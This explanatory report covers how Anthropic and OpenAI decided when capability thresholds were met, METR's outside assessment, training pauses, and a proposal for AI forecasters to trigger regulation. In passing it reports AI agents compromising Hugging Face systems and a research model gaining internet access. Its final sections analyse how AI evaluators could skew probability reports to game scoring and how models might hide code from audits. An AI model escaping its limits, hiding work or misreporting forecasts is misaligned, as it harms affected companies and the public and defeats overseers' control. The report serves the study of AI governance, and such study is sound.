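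Anthropic had prepared for this difficulty when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, by promising a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was the first test of that promise, and Anthropic published the report even though it had determined that the policy did not require one. It is usually much easier to tell whether a new model is clearly more capable than an old one than whether it has crossed a capability threshold for AI research. A report is also much less of a burden than a delayed release, so little is lost if it turns out to have been unnecessary.

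Later that month, version 3.0 of the policy replaced this arrangement with risk reports every three to six months covering all the company's publicly deployed models. Because the reports follow a schedule, nobody has to certify a capability or a probability first. But a report does not protect anyone by itself. Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

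### OpenAI's precautions in biology

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines High and Critical levels for several dangerous capabilities. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June 2025, as its models approached this level, the company described how it was strengthening its safeguards and testing. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, and treated it as High.

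OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the release, that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. It reasoned that its previous models had already been on the cusp, and that several recent improvements could together carry a model across the threshold even if each one looked minor. This reasoning guards against comparing each model only with the one before it, which may never reveal a step large enough to alarm the developer.

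The test results were mixed. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. When asked to find errors in laboratory protocols, the agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. Seven specialists who tried the agent thought it could substantially help people with laboratory experience. They also thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. According to Fortune (2025), an OpenAI employee said he could not be sure the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

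OpenAI's safeguards included a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that checks whether an answer is safe to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI chose to accept more false positives in order to miss less dangerous content. As a result, some researchers with legitimate questions will have answers withheld for as long as the precaution lasts.

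OpenAI also treated its next major model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology and again said it lacked definitive evidence. By February 2026 this precaution had become the default for its recent models, just as Anthropic's had become a default.

### From a forecast to a finding in cybersecurity

OpenAI was more open about its forecasts on cyberattacks. In November 2025 it rated its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity, but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It repeated the forecast when it released GPT-5.2-Codex, which it also rated below High. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which OpenAI published that December, includes some of the evidence. The success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges, a type of hacking puzzle, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI was therefore planning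 and evaluating as though each new model could reach High.

Eight weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision through "canary thresholds". The company had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose one benchmark for each skill. A model must pass all three to be High, but passing does not prove that it is, because the benchmarks are easier than real attacks. For example, the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice and respond.

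GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three benchmarks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. The difference between the models was small on two of the benchmarks. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the consistency benchmark, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the two tied on the hacking puzzles. Even so, OpenAI's rule is clearer than Anthropic's, because OpenAI said which results would rule the capability out.

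OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful than the system card. In a post on X quoted by Fortune (2026), he called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The difference matters for scoring OpenAI's late 2025 forecast that models would cross this threshold, because OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having crossed it only because it could not rule that out. If a precautionary designation counts as fulfilling the forecast, a company can make its own predictions come true by being cautious.

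The following August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the next level up, Critical. A model can meet that definition by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

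Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It had also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stronger safeguards (*Safety overview*, 2026).

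Astra's status was probably quicker to settle than that of Opus 4 because testers can let a model attack real software in isolation and see within days whether it succeeds. Tests of help with biological weapons have to rely on slower substitutes. The exits were different as well. OpenAI could resume its paused work by meeting the security requirements, which was within its own power. Anthropic could remove its safeguards only if it first showed that a capability was absent. (Some of Astra's delay had another cause, a two-week training pause after OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that incident.)

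Across both companies, forecasts mostly started preparations, and inconclusive tests started the safeguards themselves.

| Step | What it rested on | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic plans ASL-3 for its next top model, early 2025 | Forecast | The safeguards were ready for Opus 4 |
| Anthropic activates ASL-3 for Opus 4, May 2025 | Inconclusive tests, after the forecast | A permanent minimum for its leading models |
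| OpenAI prepares for High in biology, June 2025 | Forecast | ChatGPT agent, a month later |
| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High, July 2025 | Inconclusive tests and the trend across models | The default for later models |
| Anthropic promises sabotage reports for models beyond Opus 4.5 | Expected difficulty in judging a threshold | Regular risk reports from February 2026 |
| OpenAI plans for High in cybersecurity, December 2025 | Forecast | GPT-5.3-Codex, eight weeks later |
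| OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, February 2026 | Inconclusive tests | Stronger safeguards with each later launch |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, August 2026 | Inconclusive tests | Confirmed as Critical in 25 days |

### Companies as their own certifiers

In each of these cases, the company that built the model also decided whether the trigger had been met. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended treating ChatGPT agent as High and then found the safeguards sufficient. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the system card by the creator of the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it had put its High security controls in place. The reviewer adds that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that it had.

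Companies can also rewrite the rules. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, criticized Anthropic for this when Opus 4 was released. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, less than two months before activating ASL-3, arguing that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels. Lovely found that the main list of policy versions on Anthropic's website did not explicitly mention the removal, although a marked-up copy of the policy did.

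Anthropic replied that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4, and that it could not change the policy at will. Its board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to hold it to account. Lovely accepted the point about thresholds but noted that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing. Without those tests, it was harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's statement that it had ruled out any need for ASL-4 protections on Opus 4.

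Self-certification is more worrying when a company decides that a capability is absent, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI did with GPT-5.2-Codex, because a mistake then leaves the stronger safeguards off. The precautionary activations are weaker evidence for this criticism because the company chose the more burdensome course each time. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Trust has been able to request an external review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. The company's policy requires a review only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Even then, the reviewers publish an opinion and the company makes the decision.

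## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, declared met on expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its capability threshold for AI-accelerated research. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because Anthropic's policy lets it count progress it expects as well as progress it has observed. Anthropic had previously used a forecast to prepare safeguards early, but this time it treated a forecast as enough to meet the threshold.

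### What counts as a doubling

The threshold covers automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as weapons development, robotics and AI. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which suits the strengths of current models and is easier to assess. Faster AI research could also quickly lead to all the other dangers.

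Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The November determination concerned the second, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

To find a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. Automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. It must also seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will produce even greater acceleration.

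Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". A company progressing at double the normal rate would achieve two ninefold scaleups in one year, or 81-fold in total. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

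The rate has to reach twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Each baseline excludes cases that the other would allow.

Suppose the fastest sustained rate was ninefold a year. If progress would now have slowed to threefold without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold, then AI has doubled the rate, because a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row. But the company is only matching its old record, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic settled this case when it revised the threshold in July 2026, reasoning that if gains from AI offset a slowdown elsewhere, progress might well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating.

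Now suppose that a surge in computing power alone would have raised progress to 27-fold, and that AI raises it to 81-fold. That is double the old record but only a third faster than the company would have gone without AI, so the threshold is again not met.

The July revision was the second in four months. Anthropic said it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that speed up the work further. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

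The policy also doesn't say how probable the doubling must be, or by what date, for a company to "expect" it. A company could declare the threshold met today because it thinks a doubling is more likely than not within ten years, or it could wait until it is nearly certain of one within the next month. Under the cost-loss rule, the minimum probability depends on the cost of the measure. Better record-keeping would be worth starting at a low probability, but a long halt in training would need a higher one.

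It still makes sense to let expectations count, because a company that waits for benchmark scores may make its safety decisions a model generation late. By the time the scores reveal faster progress, Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, researchers have already done the work that produced it. The paper's title comes from a phrase in Anthropic's filing about the evidence available to the company.

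### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The report again rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found Anthropic noticeably less confident in that rating. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

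In the public version, Anthropic estimated that its leading indicators implied an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". It attributed the 2025 speed-up with some confidence to causes other than AI, but believed that its models had since been a key factor in maintaining the faster pace.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

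In the policy's example, progress at 1.97 times the normal rate gives a 76-fold scale-up in a year, compared with 81-fold at double the normal rate. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it made a result that was too close to call look like a clear negative.

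On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits to US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. US law can make a company liable for misleading investors in such a document, so Anthropic had a stronger reason to disclose this risk there than in a voluntary report.

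Zinner compares this warning with the versions in two later amendments. On 2 November Anthropic added that it had previously failed to identify such an acceleration in time, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

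The admission of 2 November is a strong argument for using a forecast, because a company that noticed one acceleration too late can't assume it will notice the next one in time.

In the 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest released model, Anthropic writes that it does not believe the model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model does not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Zinner notes that the card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Acceleration is also hard to attribute to a single model because it depends on how a whole company uses several generations of models.

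The filing leaves out which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, and when. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Without a size or a date, outsiders cannot judge whether the forecast was right. If the next two models disappoint, Anthropic could still say the forecast was about a later one.

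### What METR could check

METR (2026) had already concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey of model use that provided little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was small and its questions were coarse. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days, but said it did not intend to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

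METR's next investigation went much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

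Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

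Adding models from other developers to the analysis reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the latest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card. He argues that someone who saw only the public models could mistake the acceleration for a single jump. Outsiders who rely on public releases may therefore detect an acceleration later than the company does.

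It was harder to tell how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that AI assistance had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

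In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, the models' rate of improvement only doubled, which shows why the policy separates productivity from progress.

METR's central figures do not clearly satisfy the clause on doubling. In these figures, the new pace is 1.9 times the old one. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would have reached about 1.18 times the old pace without it, so AI has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.6. With the same 80% share, AI would have doubled the pace if the new pace were about 2.7 times the old one, which is inside METR's confidence interval but close to the top.

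The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of past progress, but METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR acknowledged that this period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

People with access to much of the same evidence reached different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the October assessment as her colleagues' work, thought the dramatic acceleration threshold had been crossed by the time that assessment came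 out.

An expected doubling is easier to defend than an observed one. If the pace was already close to double and AI was taking over more of the work, Anthropic needed to predict only a modest further increase. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic kept METR's analysis of individual bottlenecks out of the public report.

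### Evidence that only the company can release

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

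The withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic announced its determination five days after METR published, and justified it by what it expected of future models. METR had therefore seen at least some relevant forecasts but could not make them public.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. The second point is also a serious safety objection, because publishing methods for faster AI research would bring forward the danger that the threshold is meant to guard against.

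Anthropic could meet the objection without publishing the forecasts immediately. It could deposit them with METR, which could report how accurate they were once each model existed. This would start a record of how well calibrated the company's forecasts are, and METR could report a score without revealing how Anthropic achieved its progress.

METR was also less independent than a public inspector would be. Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information, and halfway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

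METR's reports improved the public evidence. They showed that the August wording was too reassuring, and gave a range for a quantity that Anthropic had described only as less than two. But METR assessed the acceleration only up to October and did not certify the November determination, so Anthropic was still certifying its own forecast.

### What the determination requires

Under the policy, Anthropic determines whether the threshold has been met. McCandlish, as Responsible Scaling Officer, makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. He and the chief executive usually approve risk reports on their own, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report if the case for going ahead is largely that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

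Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to several planned measures. It must complete ambitious research projects on defending itself against the world's best-resourced attackers. It must keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It must also assess its models systematically for harmful aims, partly by studying their internal workings, and become better at finding jailbreaks than all participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.

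None of these measures requires a pause. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It thinks a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that its models would not significantly help even a user backed by a leading state to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. But in the policy, Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

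The policy can require Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has built or will imminently build a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the AI research threshold) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic must then match their precautions and delay its own work if necessary.

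The words "will imminently" make the first commitment a forecast trigger too. Oddly, Anthropic no longer has to delay once a competitor catches up, although the danger may then be greater. The commitment is also unlikely to apply often, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

External review also depends on precise wording. It is compulsory only for a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model. A determination about expected models does not necessarily make any existing model highly capable, and Anthropic had just stated that Mythos 5.2 was not past the threshold. When review is compulsory, reviewers see everything Anthropic can legally share and judge whether the redactions were justified, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

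The planned measures partly close this gap because they include risk reports reviewed by at least one credible outside expert. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report.

The policy has no rule for withdrawing a determination. If AI progress slows next year, Anthropic would have no set criterion for concluding that November's forecast was a false alarm. This matters little for the planned measures, because better security and logs would be useful even if the acceleration never came. It would matter much more if Anthropic or a regulator later tied a training pause to the same threshold. A usable rule would state the expected acceleration and a date, and require a new determination if progress had fallen short by then.

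### The delays of 30 November

Twenty days after the determination, Amodei announced several measures that did slow the company down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents them as first voluntary steps towards the AI legislation he proposes.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, when a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation. Amodei writes that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it then had, and mainly wanted time to better protect its weights and align the model. He says the delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. The passage does not mention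 the AI research threshold.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

These measures end in different ways. The training delay has a minimum length, but Anthropic decides whether its security and alignment are good enough to resume. The release pause depends on the quality of the filters and could last weeks or years. The 14-day wait is the most predictable, because it expires automatically for each model without anyone certifying anything. But unless the company extends it, the wait ends even if staff have learned nothing about the model in that time.

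The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much two of these measures would slow AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so researchers can presumably keep improving their methods and recover most of the lost time by using them when pretraining begins.

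The 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic kept it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. The group's median estimate is that this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to each new model, and each late model also delays work on its successors.

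Amodei proposes that governments require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The estimates are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. They are also medians of very wide distributions and come from a group that favours pausing AI research as soon as possible.

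Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He is describing the sacrifice, while Lifland's estimate of two to three days describes the effect on capabilities, so the two are compatible. The delay can also give Anthropic more lead time to build safeguards, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. For example, if Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, the next model will have better protection from its first day.

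OpenAI's earlier pause had a different trigger. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It ended the pause on 1 October, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

| Decision | What prompted it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
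| Anthropic declares its AI research threshold met | Expected models and the overall rate of progress | No stated rule |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | A higher standard for the next generation | After at least six weeks, when Anthropic is satisfied |
| Anthropic pauses general release | Filters against misuse that needed improvement | When the filters improve |
| Anthropic waits before using a model for research | Each new frontier model | After 14 days |
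| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation | An incident | Ended after 11 days |

OpenAI paused after a failure had already happened, so it did not have to estimate a probability and had a specific fault to correct. Anthropic acted before any comparable failure, which is the main advantage of acting on a forecast, but it had no single fault whose repair would show that training could safely resume. Ending the pause therefore depends on a standard of security and alignment that the company sets and judges for itself.

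## A proposal to let AI forecasters trigger regulation

An outside body could instead decide when a company must pause and when it may resume. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that such a body base both decisions on forecasts from AI models that can read the company's internal records. Abaluck argues that companies would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe, so they have too little reason to pause on their own. He also thinks that tests of existing models may reveal a danger too late.

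### From forecast to pause

The regulator would commission several AI forecasters, which Abaluck calls evaluators, built on existing frontier models. Each would have read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes, so it could detect a jump in an unreleased model's abilities before the public knew the model existed.

Each evaluator would independently estimate how likely specific disasters are over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company carries on with its current plans. One forecast might give the probability that a planned release leads to a biological disaster, and another the probability that it leads to recursive self-improvement. A rule chosen in advance would combine the risks into a single figure, and the regulator would step in when that figure crossed a set level.

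Abaluck considers a pause on further frontier development the most natural response. During the pause, people would audit the company's safety. Work would resume only after the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed lower for a fixed period.

The evaluators would first have to perform well against human forecasters. In June 2026, Abaluck judged that the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. He would therefore supplement the models' forecasts with superforecasters' less frequent ones until the models were as accurate.

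Abaluck suggests taking the largest risk as one possible way to combine several risks, but this could greatly understate the overall risk. If five independent disasters each have a 9% chance, this rule gives 9%, while the chance of at least one is about 38%. He doesn't say how to combine different evaluators' estimates of the same risk. If three evaluators estimate 4%, 6% and 15%, the highest estimate would set off a 10% trigger, but the average or median would not.

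### The specimen question

Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi, two exchanges where people bet on future events. He lists five things that each question must specify and fills them in for a future OpenAI model.

| Component | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives the public general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
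| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least one million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access was a substantial contributing factor |

The condition addresses a problem with forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising COVID-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which keeps cases from rising. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that in such situations the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes.

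Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response. A correct forecast then exists, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through that response. Abaluck's question does this for OpenAI's safeguards by specifying that there are no enhanced ones. It does not account for other reactions, such as a government stockpiling vaccines after seeing the forecast.

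The question's condition will probably never be met. OpenAI has added biological safeguards to its recent models and would presumably add them to GPT-7, which would void the question. A high answer would show only how dangerous it would be to release GPT-7 without them. To decide on the actual release, a regulator needs a question that describes the safeguards OpenAI plans to use.

The causal clause would be the hardest to settle. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, 2026) sets four tests for a workable contract, the first being that people can check the result objectively. A bet that AI will cause Cheerios sales to double would fail this test, because nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. A biological attack raises the same difficulty, since investigators might find the attacker's conversations with GPT-7 and still disagree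 about whether the attack could have happened without them. Abaluck's two standards can also conflict, because a model can contribute substantially to an attack that would have happened anyway.

### Who would run it, and what it could see

A government agency or its contractor would run the evaluators. Laboratories could pilot the system, but Abaluck thinks it will ultimately need to be legally binding. Companies above a set level of computing power or capability would have to keep auditable records, open them to the evaluators, and get authorisation for any training run or release whose forecast risk exceeded a specified threshold.

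Access on this scale endangers trade secrets. If a Claude model read all of OpenAI's code through an ordinary commercial connection, Anthropic might be able to reconstruct it. Abaluck would therefore run the evaluators in secure facilities with no outgoing network access. The only outputs would be the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Those facilities would hold several companies' secrets, so spies would have a strong reason to attack them. A company that had to stop work would surely demand to see the explanation, which might also describe a competitor's research.

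A company that seriously weakened oversight by deliberately concealing information would face major civil penalties, the loss of its authorisation to train or release frontier models, and criminal liability. Abaluck would increase the penalties if the concealment foreseeably endangered the public. Regular audits would check that the records were complete. Abaluck accepts that nobody can entirely prevent AI models from hiding code, and wants the evaluators to allow for this in their forecasts.

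The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rival system in which third-party assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk. The regulator would use a weighted average of their estimates. The group expects companies to press the assessors to judge their models safe, and concedes that building an institution that can withstand this pressure is difficult.

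Software is harder to lobby, but the companies would still write the records it uses. Once staff know that a candid memo can raise the forecast and stop their project, they have a reason to keep their doubts out of research notes. Penalties for concealment would not help much, because it is hard to prosecute someone for not writing down a worry.

### The open threshold

Abaluck leaves the trigger level to later analysis, saying only that a risk of extinction above 10% within the next year would require immediate action. Lower levels are harder to judge because even a modest risk of extinction could justify a shutdown. The cost-loss rule implies the same when the preventable loss is enormous.

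The AI Futures Project gives the example of a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month. A company at that limit would run a risk of about 11% a year, and three such companies would together run a risk of about 30% a year. The example concerns an irreversible AI takeover, which might not kill everyone, so these figures are not strictly comparable with Abaluck's. Even so, the cap would permit roughly the level of danger that Abaluck considers clearly unacceptable.

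The group calls its cap "enormously high". It derived the cap from the total risk it thought the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China, about 40%, compared with 75% at full speed. Abaluck's 10% figure is a judgement about what society should tolerate. A regulator that adopted it might find that no available policy, including a pause, could bring the risk that low.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

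When a forecast makes the company stop work, nobody finds out whether the disaster would have happened. The evaluators' track records would therefore include only the forecasts that let work continue.

This can reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose the trigger is 10%, and the agency gives each evaluator a Brier penalty but drops any question whose condition fails. An evaluator that believes the risk is 5% and reports 5% has an expected penalty of 0.0475. If it reports 11% instead, it triggers a pause that voids the question, and it receives no penalty. The bias reverses if the agency awards one point, minus the penalty, for every question that resolves. An evaluator that believes the risk is 12% can then expect 0.89 points for reporting 9.9%, and none for reporting 12%, which would trigger the pause. If the agency trains or selects AI evaluators on these scores, it will tend to get models with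 the bias, even if the models don't aim for points.

The problem extends beyond the Brier score. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that in some markets used to guide decisions, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing the worse option to win. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes a solution that Chen and colleagues published in 2014. The decision-maker chooses partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being chosen, and gives more weight to scores that follow unlikely choices. A regulator could randomly allow one in every 100 releases it would otherwise block, and count the resulting scores 100 times. But if an evaluator is right that a release has a 12% chance of killing a million people, allowing it would kill 120,000 people on average.

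A safer approach is to score forecasts of an observable outcome related to the disaster. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) shows that this separates the forecasters' scores from the decision, so nobody has to randomise the decision. Abaluck's validation questions could serve this purpose. They cover benchmark scores of unreleased models, security incidents short of disaster, and success at persuading people to do things such as exercise. For another question, evaluators would predict how much a new model can speed up the training of older ones. On a small version of this task, Claude Mythos Preview made training about 52 times faster, compared with four times for a skilled human. The regulator could run many of these tests during a pause, although a pause would interfere with questions about release dates.

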